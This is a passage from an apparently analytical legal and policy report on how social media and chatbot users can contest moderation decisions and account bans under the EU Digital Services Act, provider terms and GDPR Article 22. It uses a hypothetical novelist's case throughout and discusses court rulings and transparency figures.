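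Still, the volume of complaints in Europe matters for the American dispute over whether appeals would overwhelm platforms. The largest services there decided about 246,000 complaints a day, probably without examining most of them closely. At 15 minutes each, the work would have needed more than 12,000 full-time reviewers, so staff either spent much less time on a typical complaint or supervised software that did much of the reviewing. This is good evidence that platforms can run an appeal system on this scale, but weaker evidence that they can give each user a careful human review.

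### Outside dispute bodies

If the platform rejects her complaint, the novelist can go to any dispute body that a national regulator has certified for that kind of case. She can also skip the internal complaint, and she can sue at any stage. A body's certificate lasts up to five years. To get one, it must have relevant expertise, be independent of platforms and users, and not pay its members according to who wins.

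The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 if the dispute is highly complex. If the novelist applied on 1 June, she could expect an answer by 30 August, six months after she lost the account. She would pay nothing or a nominal fee. If she won, the platform would have to pay the body's fees and her reasonable expenses. If she lost, she wouldn't owe the platform anything unless she had clearly acted in bad faith.

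The main weakness is that the result isn't binding. Article 21 requires both sides to engage in good faith, but the platform can keep the novelist's account closed even if the decision is in her favour. She would have to go to court to get a binding order. A platform can also decline to take part if a dispute about the same material and grounds has already been resolved.

Users choose the dispute settlement body and platforms pay most of the cost, so a body that often sides with users may attract more cases and income. Banning pay linked to results for the body's members removes the most direct incentive to favor users, but the body as a whole still benefits from being popular with them.

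Few people take a dispute to an outside body. Maynard found 14,989 such disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 1,800 complaints that the platforms had decided and not reversed. The outside bodies decided 7,770 disputes in that period, 6,641 of them (85.5%) against the platform. The European Commission reported a lower rate for the first half of the year, when outside bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of the cases they closed.

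The two figures cover different services, so they don't show that platforms got worse. People with strong cases may be more likely to persist after a rejection, which would raise the rate of wins. Some decisions are also made by default, which can raise it further.

An outside body has to see the novelist's post to judge whether it was a threat, but she may no longer have a copy once her account is closed. Appeals Centre Europe, a certified body in Dublin, handles disputes with platforms including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. If the platform doesn't send the post, the Centre decides in the user's favour by default, so a platform can't win a dispute by ignoring it.

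Defaults can greatly increase the share of disputes that users win. Suppose a body decides 100 disputes, and the platform sends the content in only 40. If the body finds a mistake in half of those 40, users win 20 disputes on the merits and 60 by default. The platform loses 80% of the disputes, although the reviewers disagreed with it in only half of the cases they could examine.

Maynard does not separate defaults from other decisions. If the 52% rate from the first half of 2025 had held among disputes that the bodies examined, about 5,400 of the 7,770 decisions would have been defaults. That number is an estimate based on the 52% rate, but it shows why the 85.5% figure is a poor measure of how often platforms are wrong.

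A win by default is also less useful to the novelist than a win on the merits. It includes no finding that her post was harmless, and a platform that didn't send the post may not reopen her account either. Platforms must publish the share of outside decisions they carry out, which matters more to someone locked out of an account than the share of disputes users win.

### People who misuse complaints

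Article 23 addresses one of providers' main worries, that bad-faith appeals will take up reviewers' time. If someone frequently files "manifestly unfounded" complaints, the platform must warn them and then stop processing their complaints for a reasonable period. A single mistaken complaint from the novelist wouldn't qualify. The platform must assess each case individually, considering how many unfounded complaints the person has filed, what share of the total they make up, how serious the misuse is and, if possible, what the person intended.

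The rule works best against one person who complains constantly. It is much less useful against someone with thousands of fake accounts, because no single account complains often enough to count as a frequent offender.

Platforms used this power 1,654,304 times in the second half of 2025, according to Maynard, and YouTube accounted for 1,516,915 of those suspensions. If each YouTube suspension followed just two unfounded complaints, those complaints would make up more than 40% of the roughly seven million that YouTube reported. YouTube may receive that many unfounded complaints, which would help explain its low reversal rate, or it may be too quick to call complaints unfounded. A regulator could find out by checking a sample, which would be worth doing because users who lose access to the complaint system can't use it to object.

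Article 23 also requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, after warning them. But it does not require platforms to warn users before closing their accounts for breaking the platform's own terms. Nearly all moderation enforces those terms, so the novelist and most people like her can lose their accounts without warning. The closest substitute is Article 14, which requires platforms to enforce their terms proportionately.

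### Appeals with no room to explain

The novelist's best argument is that Martin is a character in a book, but until recently she might have had no way to make that argument in an appeal on Facebook or Instagram. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that the two platforms did not let users effectively challenge moderation decisions (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Neither platform's appeal system appeared to let users give explanations or supporting evidence, EUbusiness reported. Meta disagreed that it had breached the DSA, according to RTÉ's *EU finds Meta and TikTok in breach of transparency rules*.

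Facebook and Instagram reversed about 5.5 million decisions in the second half of 2025. If the Commission was right, few of the users who won could have added anything to the case, so Meta must mostly have looked again at the same posts and accounts and reached a different result. This suggests that many of the first decisions were careless, and that the appeals worked worst for people like the novelist, whose post looks like a threat until she explains it.

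On 30 November 2026, the European Commission made commitments from Meta legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026), Meta will let users explain their complaint in a text box and attach up to three files. The novelist could attach her draft chapter, and someone accused of running a page that isn't theirs could attach proof of ownership. The Commission opened its proceedings in April 2024, almost three years before Meta's deadline for making these changes.

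It is unclear whether anyone will read what users submit with their appeals. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, notes that Meta apparently automates much of its complaint handling as well as its moderation, and doubts that a text box and attachments will be enough in cases of wrongful bans. Martha Dimitratou, who runs the campaign group Repro Uncensored, told the same outlet that the group had documented more than 700 reports across Europe in 2026, over 360 of them from EU countries. Account holders said their attempts to get redress under the DSA were largely unsuccessful.

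People bring cases to a campaign group because something has gone wrong, so these reports can't show how often Meta's appeals fail. But Dimitratou's demands address two gaps in Article 20. Dimitratou wants Meta to explain who will examine the new evidence and what part automation will play. Dimitratou also wants clear deadlines for lifting wrongful bans, whereas the DSA requires only that platforms act in a "timely" manner and "without undue delay".

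The Commission told Ströbele Romero that ending this part of the case did not mean it had found Meta compliant with all the rules on reporting content. The Commission can open new proceedings, but it currently has none against Meta over content moderation or complaints.

### The Oversight Board's first account case

Meta's Oversight Board takes cases from around the world and is separate from the dispute bodies under the DSA. For years the Board could rule on individual posts but not on closed accounts. *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), a pilot case that Meta referred to the Board, was its first decision on a permanent ban.

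The Board agreed with the ban in this case, which made it an unusual case for examining unfair bans. An Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers had posted two images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board found these to be credible threats and considered a permanent ban necessary and proportionate. The account holder submitted no statement.

The Board drew much of its criticism of appeals from more than 750 public comments. Many people wrote that Meta had banned them for posting child sexual exploitation material when they had posted nothing like it. Others blamed hackers. Some said they could not appeal or download their content, and others said Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. A few said they had opened new accounts to pay for Meta's premium support and still got no meaningful help.

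These accounts have the same limit as Repro Uncensored's reports, and the Oversight Board calls many of them anecdotal. But they match what Board members hear directly from users. In *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, Board member McConnell gives a personal account of the case and describes a "constant drumbeat" of complaints from people who can see no reason for their ban and want to reach a human being.

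The Board found clearer evidence of problems in Meta's published rules. On one page, users might face a 30-day restriction on creating content after five strikes, and on another, after ten. Meta also did not publish all the penalties it could impose on Instagram accounts. Meta had restricted this account ten times, seven of them for 30 days, but each restriction only stopped the user from broadcasting live. Meta told the Board that it does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its policies, so the next penalty after losing live video was losing the account. The Board suggested penalties in between, such as making an account read-only for a set period.

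Meta had also been slow to act on the threats, reviewing them only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. The Board thought this was unfair to both sides, since quicker enforcement would have protected her and given the account holder more chances to understand the rules and change his behaviour. Procedural rights for accused users therefore don't always harm the people they threaten.

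The Board wants Meta and other platforms to follow a set of principles. Platforms should tell users immediately which rule they broke, what the penalty is and how to appeal, and users should still be able to see this information after losing their account. Platforms should also disclose what part automation or a government request played. Users should be able to give written reasons for an appeal, and running the case through the same automated process again doesn't count as an effective appeal. The Board also wants platforms to prioritise human review in "edge cases", especially where a single violation can close an account.

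That last principle is weaker than Skeadas and colleagues' recommendation of human review before permanent bans of established accounts. It also depends on edge cases being recognised, and a classifier may label the novelist's post about the soup a clear threat.

In the EU, Articles 17 and 20 already make several of these principles legal duties. Elsewhere, they depend largely on what Meta chooses to do. *Meta's Oversight Board says account bans lack due process, transparency* (2026) reports that the company welcomed the decision and promised initial responses after reviewing the recommendations, although the Board had made no formal ones because the case was a pilot. The Board expects to issue some in later account cases. McConnell says Meta has started to address some of the problems, for instance with an AI support assistant that helps users see why a post was removed and how to appeal.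 The Board still has no mandate to hear appeals from banned users, so a novelist in Toronto who lost her account over the same post could not take her case to it.

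## What chatbot users are told and can appeal when they are flagged

Suppose the novelist in Lisbon types her question about Martin and the poison into a chatbot instead of posting about it on social media, and the provider closes her account. The provider's own terms mostly determine what she is told and what she can do next. OpenAI and Anthropic describe a way to contest a ban, but they promise much less than the DSA requires of a platform. EU law may also entitle her to the provider's reasons, though scholars disagree about this, and it probably doesn't entitle her to an appeal.

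### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

When OpenAI acts against a user, it "may notify" them with details and reasons, and it "may reassess" the action if they object by email or through its support page. Its only firm commitment about appeals is to reverse the action if the user wins, and it doesn't commit to considering the appeal at all. OpenAI says it "will" tell people who report someone else's content whether it acted, "as appropriate", so a person who reports a shared chat has a slightly better assurance of hearing the outcome than the user who shared it.

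OpenAI has described doing more than its terms promise. In its DSA report for 2024, it described human review of appeals over closed accounts. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* mentions only "human oversight" of its automated systems and safeguards against mistakes. OpenAI published the details in separate templates, so the vaguer wording doesn't show that people stopped reading appeals. But both documents describe past practice, which OpenAI could change without breaking a promise.

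Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, the company may warn a user or "throttle, limit, suspend, or terminate" her access if it only suspects that she "may have violated" the policy. Users agree to this policy in their contract, Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025). Elsewhere, Anthropic describes acting when it learns that a user "has violated" its policies. The difference could matter on appeal. If suspicion is enough, Anthropic could reply that its suspicion was reasonable when it banned the novelist, even if she proved that Martin is fictional.

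To appeal, she would log in with the banned account and fill in a form. Anthropic says its Safeguards team "can further investigate" the ban, and warns that replies are currently slower than normal. The table compares these commitments with those on OpenAI's moderation page and in its 2024 report.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Permitted ("may notify") | Warns users about prompts it thinks break the rules, but makes no express promise to announce a ban |
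| Reasons | Permitted, as part of the notice | No promise |
| Appeal | By email or through support; OpenAI "may reassess" | By a form after login; staff "can" investigate |
| Human review | Described for closed accounts in 2024, but not promised | A staff team handles requests, but Anthropic doesn't promise that a person decides |
| Result of a successful appeal | Promised: OpenAI reverses the action | No promise |
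| Deadline | None | None |
| Copy of the user's data | Not mentioned | Promised for personal accounts, with limits after some violations |

Chatbot appeals have no fixed deadline for an answer, and the DSA doesn't set one for complaints to social media platforms either. But a platform user who gets no satisfactory answer can go to an outside dispute body, while a chatbot user who hears nothing can only write again or find a lawyer.

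Anthropic's promise of a data export is the most valuable entry in the table because it applies even if no one at the company agrees with the user.

Anthropic requires more process from some of its customers than it promises its own users. Under its usage policy, a business that uses Claude to help decide whether to dismiss a worker, evict a tenant or suspend a student must tell the affected person that it used AI. Before the business acts on a recommendation, a qualified person with authority to change it must review it. Anthropic's list of high-risk decisions doesn't include closing a chatbot account. Losing an account is usually less serious than losing a home, and Anthropic closes far more accounts than any landlord evicts tenants, but neither difference explains why it couldn't promise a human decision on appeal to someone who has built years of work in her account.

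### Restrictions a user might not notice

A banned user knows that something has happened, but a user may not know if Anthropic "throttles" her (slows or caps her use), because a busy server can have the same effect. Anthropic's usage policy does not commit the company to telling her. OpenAI likewise reserves the power to limit access to its products, stop a user from sharing particular content and block particular search results, and says only that it "may notify" users when it does any of these.

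Switching a user to a weaker model is even harder to detect. Anthropic dropped its plan to make Fable 5 secretly perform worse for some users, but its usage policy has no general rule against hidden restrictions. Anthropic's power to "limit" access is probably broad enough to allow them.

If a classifier mistakes a novelist's crime fiction for crime and she gets answers from a weaker model than the one she pays for, she is likely to conclude that the product is poor. She may cancel her subscription, and the provider will record an unhappy customer without learning that its classifier was wrong. A short label on each affected reply would solve most of this problem. The label would also help someone test which wordings get past the classifier, so a provider might reasonably omit it for the most dangerous subjects, such as pathogens.

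Anthropic tells users that a blocked reply "does not by itself indicate a violation" of its policy. That is useful to a novelist who might otherwise worry that each refusal brings her closer to a ban, but it would be more useful if Anthropic also told her which refusals count toward a ban.

A user who thinks a warning is mistaken can contest it through a separate route, by emailing Anthropic with the details. For developers who build Claude into their own products, a warning reflects the level of violations across the entire developer account. A developer with 10,000 crime writers as customers might have to work out which customers caused the warning before knowing what to contest.

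A user can also lose access because of someone else. If Anthropic pauses an organisation over "unusual activity", members whose own accounts are in good standing are told about the pause when they log in and can click a button to request a review. This is sensible because they don't have to prove anything about their own conduct to start a review. Anthropic commits only to letting them ask its staff "to take another look".

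### Being cruel to Claude

Since 12 November 2026, Anthropic has also prohibited "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models. It announced the rule on 8 October while examining whether AI systems could have interests that deserve moral consideration, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026). The company intends the rule for extreme cases of repeated cruelty "with no discernible purpose". CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) adds that the rule exempts common forms of frustration and pushback, dark creative themes and model testing.

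The exemptions should protect a novelist who has Claude play Martin's victim through a long, unpleasant scene. But they depend on the user's purpose, which the flagged text often doesn't show. If she planned the novel on paper and used Claude only for the victim's lines, the chat would contain pages of cruelty but no plot.

Sood (2026) points out in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* that the main sanction for bullying is for Claude to end the conversation, and that the policy doesn't explicitly mention bans for it. But a general clause lets Anthropic suspend or terminate access for a suspected violation of any rule in the policy.

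When Claude ends a chat, the same model that received the messages has classified them as abusive. This falls well short of the impartial decision-maker that *Goldberg* required, but losing one conversation is far too minor to justify human review. That would change if Anthropic counted ended chats towards a suspension, as OpenAI may do when it ends several chats with a user who seems fixated on violence. A provider that does this should let the user contest the ended chats before the suspension, or at least when it takes effect.

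### What the Transparency Index measures

The broadest comparison of AI companies' disclosures is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual project led by academics. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how many of 100 items of information they disclosed. The average score was about 41. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were in a middle group of seven that averaged 36, while xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each.

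Two of the 100 items cover how companies enforce their usage policies. A company scores on one if it discloses how it enforces its policy, and on the other if it publishes statistics on how often it does so. Earlier editions had items on whether companies justify enforcement and allow appeals, but Wan and colleagues replaced these with the statistics item and one on regional differences in policy. A company can now earn full marks for its usage policy without giving banned users reasons or hearing their appeals.

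The change makes the Index less useful here. It came shortly before Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold from one half-year to the next, when a yearly comparison of appeal systems would have been more valuable. The overall scores are also a poor guide to how companies treat users, since many of the items concern training data, computing power and energy use.

In the Index, Anthropic scored on every item that OpenAI did, except a reward scheme for reporting flaws and a policy on keeping and deleting data. So if OpenAI scored on either enforcement item, Anthropic did too. This is consistent with Anthropic publishing its number of bans, but companies get credit in the Index for publishing a number regardless of what share of the bans were mistakes.

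The average had been 58 in 2024, but Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the earlier items unchanged and made several others stricter, so the two averages measure different things. The fall therefore doesn't prove that companies became more secretive, though some did stop disclosing things. Companies also cooperated less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies the Index team contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%, and that the team had to prepare Anthropic's initial report itself.

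### Whether ChatGPT hosts what users type

The DSA requires every hosting service to give reasons, but only online platforms to offer appeals. The novelist's rights against a chatbot provider therefore depend on whether it stores her question at her request and whether it spreads the question to the public.

Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT hosts what users type. A user provides her prompt and, though she doesn't expressly ask OpenAI to store it, she expects to be able to return to the conversation and perhaps share it, which requires OpenAI to keep her words. Lorente and Gardhouse treat this as an implied request. They also point out that the DSA's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, use the phrase "direct request" for publishing a user's information but not for storing it, which suggests that an indirect request is enough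 for storage.

Hacker and colleagues take the opposite view in a 2023 paper that Lorente and Gardhouse quote. They argue that users request information from a generative model but "can hardly be said to provide" it, because the model writes the text. They also rely on a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that a company can lose its status as a host if it stops being neutral, for example by promoting what its users post. A chatbot is even less neutral, because it writes the text itself.

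Lorente and Gardhouse accept this for the model's replies but not for the user's prompts. Their argument seems better for a banned user, because the provider usually bans her over what she typed. Hacker and colleagues' argument about the replies doesn't settle whether the provider was hosting her prompts.

Their idea of an implied request is less secure. It could make a host of almost any website that stores what people type, including an airline site that saves a customer's last search. It also fits poorly with temporary chats, which OpenAI keeps for 30 days. A user who chooses a temporary chat is asking OpenAI not to keep a lasting record, so it would be odd to say she requested the 30 days of storage. If the novelist had asked about poison in a temporary chat out of caution, she might have a weaker claim to be given reasons than if she had used an ordinary chat.

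Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion on different grounds, arguing that chatbots host the feedback they store to personalise results. This argument helps a banned user less, because the provider collects the feedback largely for its own purposes.

Lorente and Gardhouse's answer on publication goes against the novelist, because publication under the DSA means making information easily available to a potentially unlimited number of people, and a private prompt reaches only the provider. A shared link comes closer, because anyone who has it can open the chat, but ChatGPT has no public directory where strangers could find it. Meta has introduced features that show users' chatbot conversations publicly, which arguably makes that part of its chatbot an online platform.

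Custom GPTs are different. They are versions of ChatGPT that paying users set up with instructions and files and can offer to others. The creator deliberately stores this material, which remains until the creator deletes it, and any registered user can find and open a public GPT. A public GPT counts as published even if hardly anyone uses it, because publication depends on availability, not audience size.

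### A banned account and a removed GPT

Suppose OpenAI closes the novelist's account over her private question about Martin. If Lorente and Gardhouse are right, Article 17 turns OpenAI's "may notify" into a duty to give her a full statement of reasons, so she could answer the actual accusation. But because her prompt was never public, Articles 20 and 21 would not give her the right to have OpenAI consider her answer or to take the case to a dispute body. She would be left with OpenAI's voluntary appeal and the courts.

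If Hacker and colleagues are right about prompts as well as replies, she loses the right to reasons too.

Now suppose she has published a GPT that helps crime writers invent poisonings, and OpenAI removes it from the GPT Store, its public directory. She wrote the instructions and uploaded her research notes, so she clearly provided information and asked OpenAI to store it. Objections based on the model's replies don't change that. Because OpenAI also made the GPT public, she has the full set of rights under Articles 17, 20 and 21, as long as a certified body handles that kind of dispute.

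| OpenAI's action | Reasons (Article 17) | Complaint (Article 20) | Outside body (Article 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans her over a private prompt, if ChatGPT doesn't host prompts | No | No | No |
| Bans her over a private prompt, if it does | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| Disables a link to a chat she shared | Yes, if it hosts prompts | Probably not | Probably not |
| Removes her public GPT | Yes | Yes | Yes |

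OpenAI might dispute the last row by arguing that the GPT Store is only a side feature of ChatGPT. The DSA's definition of an online platform excludes publication that is a minor and purely ancillary part of another service, such as the comments section of a newspaper. The argument looks weak because OpenAI's own DSA report describes its catalogue of GPTs as a separate service, with a section of selected GPTs and a leaderboard of popular ones.

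The answer in the second row is "Probably not" because she could argue that a ban on the whole account is broader than the private chat behind it. The account may also give her access to public GPTs and a developer forum, which are online platforms, and closing it shuts her out of those too. Article 20 covers decisions to close a user's account over information she provided, and it doesn't expressly require that information to have been public. OpenAI could reply that the DSA applies to each part of a mixed service separately. An example from Vermeulen and Lemoine supports this reply. The European Commission designated Snapchat as a very large platform for its social networking but not for its messaging. She would have a better case if she had published a GPT herself, because the ban would then take down something public.

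It is also unclear whether Article 17 applies when a provider switches a user to a weaker model. The article covers suspending part of a service as well as all of it. If OpenAI counts as hosting prompts and gives a paying user a weaker model because her prompts seem to break its rules, she has arguably lost part of the service and should get an explanation. But a provider could say that she still has the whole service and that choosing a model for each question is how the service works.

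The law thus gives the novelist the most process over a GPT she could rebuild in an afternoon, and the least over an account that may hold a year of drafts. This makes little sense under the *Mathews* factors, but it makes more sense if appeals are meant to protect public debate, which is not directly harmed when a private chat ends. Lawmakers wrote the DSA for companies that publish other people's speech, and in 2022 few people kept a year of drafts with a chatbot.

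### What designation as a search engine adds

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine (VLOSE). According to Hajdari's *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, OpenAI had reported about 159 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function, more than three times the threshold for designation. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that answers prompts partly by searching the web. The designation brings the risk assessments, audits and data access rules described earlier. The law firm Slaughter and May also expects closer scrutiny of the advertisements OpenAI recently began showing in ChatGPT.

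None of these duties entitles a banned user to an appeal. Articles 20 and 21 apply to online platforms, but the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine. A search engine can still take complaints, as Google Search does. Lorente and Gardhouse would go slightly further and treat every search engine as a hosting service, which would also require search engines to give reasons. They acknowledge that scholars haven't reached a consensus on this.

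Designation may still help the novelist indirectly. Because the risk assessment must cover effects on fundamental rights, OpenAI would have to assess whether it wrongly cuts people off, at least from search. Designated services must also publish a short, clear summary of their terms, including the available remedies. OpenAI will have to describe its appeals there, though it could accurately write that it "may reassess".

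Article 14 of the DSA requires every intermediary service, not only platforms, to enforce its terms proportionately. If ChatGPT's search function is a search engine under the DSA, OpenAI has this duty whether or not it hosts users' prompts. The novelist could complain to Portugal's regulator that closing her account over one question was disproportionate. The regulator would probably pass the complaint to Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, which helps the Commission supervise ChatGPT. A regulator could then investigate OpenAI, but it wouldn't decide her appeal.

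Much depends on which ChatGPT features the designation covers. Il Sole 24 Ore observed that it refers simply to "ChatGPT", although only some of ChatGPT's features resemble a search engine. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* gives the example of a local election, where asking ChatGPT to name the candidates should fall under the new duties, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function might count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess anyway.

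A narrow reading would have strange results for flagged users. Lorente and Gardhouse cite a figure of 46% for the share of queries in which ChatGPT uses search, and it often does so automatically. The novelist's question about a poison would fall under the search rules if ChatGPT looked it up on the web, but might fall outside them if ChatGPT answered from its training. That difference has no bearing on whether the ban was fair, and she may not have noticed it.

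According to The Next Web's analysis, the Commission had a reason not to call ChatGPT a platform. EU law shields companies from liability for material that other people upload, and treating a chatbot's conversations as user content could have extended that shield to text the company's own model wrote. That is a serious concern about the model's replies, but it isn't a good reason to deny users an appeal. A legislature could require providers to hear appeals about flagged user messages without treating the model's replies as user content.

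### What the companies treat as covered

OpenAI's reports suggest that it accepts more obligations under the DSA than the narrowest reading would require. Its 2024 report included ChatGPT account terminations for content violations. Its report for 2025 lists ChatGPT among the services covered, along with ChatGPT Search, GPTs, its developer forum and the video generator Sora. OpenAI also cites Article 24, which sets extra reporting duties for online platforms, so it evidently regards at least one of these services as a platform.

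In the same report, OpenAI writes that users may challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20, but it doesn't identify those decisions in the cover letter. They could be limited to decisions about public GPTs and forum posts, for which the legal duty is clearest, or include every ban. The novelist would want to know which, because an Article 20 complaint comes with legal guarantees, while OpenAI's general terms offer her an email address.

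In the 2024 report, OpenAI described human review of appeals over terminated accounts. It didn't mention human review of appeals over removed GPTs, although it said that software could remove them automatically. The legal right to complain is strong for removed GPTs but doubtful for terminated accounts. OpenAI checks a GPT when its creator first makes it shareable and again when the creator submits it to the store. A crime writer's GPT about poison could fail both checks without anyone at OpenAI looking at it.

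Outsiders also can't easily tell from OpenAI's 2025 data how many people it suspended. OpenAI counts some warnings as suspensions of service, and it counts each action separately when it takes several over one piece of content. A user who got a warning and kept her account could therefore be counted in the same category as someone locked out for a month.

Anthropic takes a narrower position. In its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), it states that only "some aspects" of Claude.ai fall within the DSA. The overview doesn't list them, but it describes blocking web addresses through Anthropic's search provider, which suggests that web search is one. It also mentions acting against accounts, but doesn't say whether that includes bans over ordinary private chats. An EU user who loses a Claude account therefore can't tell from the overview whether Anthropic thinks it owes them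 a statement of reasons.

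## Whether rights against automated decisions cover a flagged user

A banned chatbot user in the EU may have a second set of rights that don't depend on whether the chatbot counts as a hosting service or a platform. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that software makes about people without real human involvement. If it covers the novelist's ban, she can insist that a person review it. The main doubt is whether losing a chatbot account is serious enough for Article 22 to apply.

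### What counts as an automated decision

Article 22 applies when:

- a company makes a decision about an individual;
- it bases the decision solely on automated processing of personal data;
- the decision has a legal effect on the person or "similarly significantly affects" them.

The article gives people a right "not to be subject to" such decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted this right in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the credit agency involved. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the court held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which nobody has to invoke. A provider that bans people automatically must therefore comply before the novelist or anyone else complains.

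A ban is clearly a decision, but a flag that an employee later acts on is harder to classify. In SCHUFA, a person could not get credit because of a score from the German agency (William Fry, *ECJ Says No in SCHUFA Case*). The CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract. The agency, and not just the lender, therefore has to comply with Article 22 (Boardman, *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*).

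Suppose a classifier gives the novelist's question a high score for violence and an employee then closes her account. If employees ban almost everyone with such a score, a court could treat the score as the real decision. But employees might also agree with the classifier that often because it is accurate. How long they spend on each case, and whether they read the whole conversation, would be better evidence of whether they make the decision themselves.

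The comparison with SCHUFA isn't exact. The CJEU was partly concerned that a lender might be unable to explain a score that another company had calculated. A chatbot provider usually runs both the classifier and the review, so it can explain both.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, the drivers argued that no person had meaningfully intervened, that they had lost vital income and that they had no chance to respond. Uber replied that its staff had reviewed the cases. The court found the staff's role little more than symbolic, partly because Uber hadn't shown what qualifications they had. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that Uber later had to pay €584,000 in penalties for not complying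 with the ruling.

A provider can avoid Article 22 by having a competent person make each decision. The novelist would then have no right under the article to a second review, even if the first reviewer had misread her question. OpenAI reported that in 2024 staff typically reviewed violations that could lead to an account ban, so many of its bans may fall outside Article 22. Anthropic's bans are less likely to fall outside it, given how many accounts the company bans.

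### A hidden restriction on X

One Dutch case began when X mistakenly flagged a lawful post. In October 2023, Danny Mekić posted a link to a news article about an EU plan to scan private chats for child abuse material. His post contained the Dutch word for child pornography. Software at X, which the court papers call Twitter, flagged the post and hid his account from search results. X didn't tell him, and he found out only because other users couldn't find him. Five days later, X reviewed the restriction, decided it was a mistake and lifted it, again without telling him.

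Mekić took X to court for an explanation, and Rechtbank Amsterdam (2024), the city's district court, largely agreed with him. X argued that the restriction wasn't an automated decision because people had set the software's parameters. The court replied that a decision is automated unless a person takes part in that particular decision, with the power to change it and all the relevant information. This reasoning matters for every classifier, since people always choose what it looks for and where to set its threshold.

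The court also found the effect on Mekić significant. He used the account to promote himself professionally, so being harder to find affected his work. The court's second reason was that X might have reported him to NCMEC, which could have led to trouble entering the United States. It relied on this risk even though X denied making any report and the court found too little evidence that it had. The court evidently considered what the restriction could have led to, as well as what happened.

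Rechtbank Amsterdam faulted X for not telling Mekić at the time that it had restricted his account, which would have let him object. It did not criticise X for restricting the account while X checked the post. The court ordered X to explain the decision within a month or pay €4,000 a day. In a separate case, it found that hiding the account without giving reasons breached the DSA, according to Golunova (2024), in *[NL] District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA*. BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices* describes a similar Belgian ruling that Meta had failed to give a user the information the GDPR requires about automated decisions.

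A chatbot provider that secretly switches the novelist to a weaker model also makes an automated decision. But she has no audience to lose, and a court might consider a few days of worse answers too minor for the right to apply. She would have a better case if the switch lasted months on a paid account she used for work. A single refusal would almost certainly not be enough.

### When a provider may ban people automatically

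Article 22 permits a significant automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it or if the person has explicitly consented. Accepting a long set of terms probably doesn't count as explicit consent, so most providers would have to rely on the contract.

A provider could argue that it needs automated bans to enforce its terms against thousands of abusive accounts a day. The novelist could reply that an automatic suspension would be enough until a person has checked the conversation. Her argument is stronger if her account is long established.

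The rules are stricter when a decision uses sensitive data, such as information about a person's health, religion or sexual orientation. The provider then needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. People tell chatbots a lot about their health, so the stricter rules could apply to many flags. For example, someone banned over messages about her own suicidal thoughts could argue that the provider used health data to ban her.

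If the provider relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the novelist obtain human intervention, give her side and contest the decision. Unlike the DSA and the companies' own terms, the GDPR also sets a fixed deadline. The provider must tell her within a month what it has done about her request, or within three months if the request is complex.

A flagged user who relies on these rights can't take the case to one of the DSA's outside dispute bodies, but she can complain to a data protection regulator or sue. Suing can take far longer than the penalty itself. Mekić represented himself in the district court, and the dispute over his explanation was still before an appeals court two and a half years after a five-day restriction.

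### What the provider has to explain

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, a person subject to an automated decision of this kind can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it. The CJEU interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), where a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment.

The CJEU held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. It could help to tell the customer how different personal data would have changed the result. If a company says the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

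An adequate explanation to the novelist would probably identify the messages that led to the ban and the type of violation the classifier detected. A provider could reasonably argue against telling her which wording would have avoided the flag, because that information could help users evade detection.

A platform that withholds information about its moderation would have to justify doing so in detail. After the ruling for Mekić, X gave him its internal moderation notes with large parts blacked out. In April 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal read the originals and rejected most of the redactions, according to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026). X had not shown, for example, how letting Mekić see certain content labels would help anyone get around its systems. The court let X leave out employees' names. X could also leave out the exact times of automated actions, because the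 dates were enough for Mekić and bots could exploit knowledge of how fast its systems respond.

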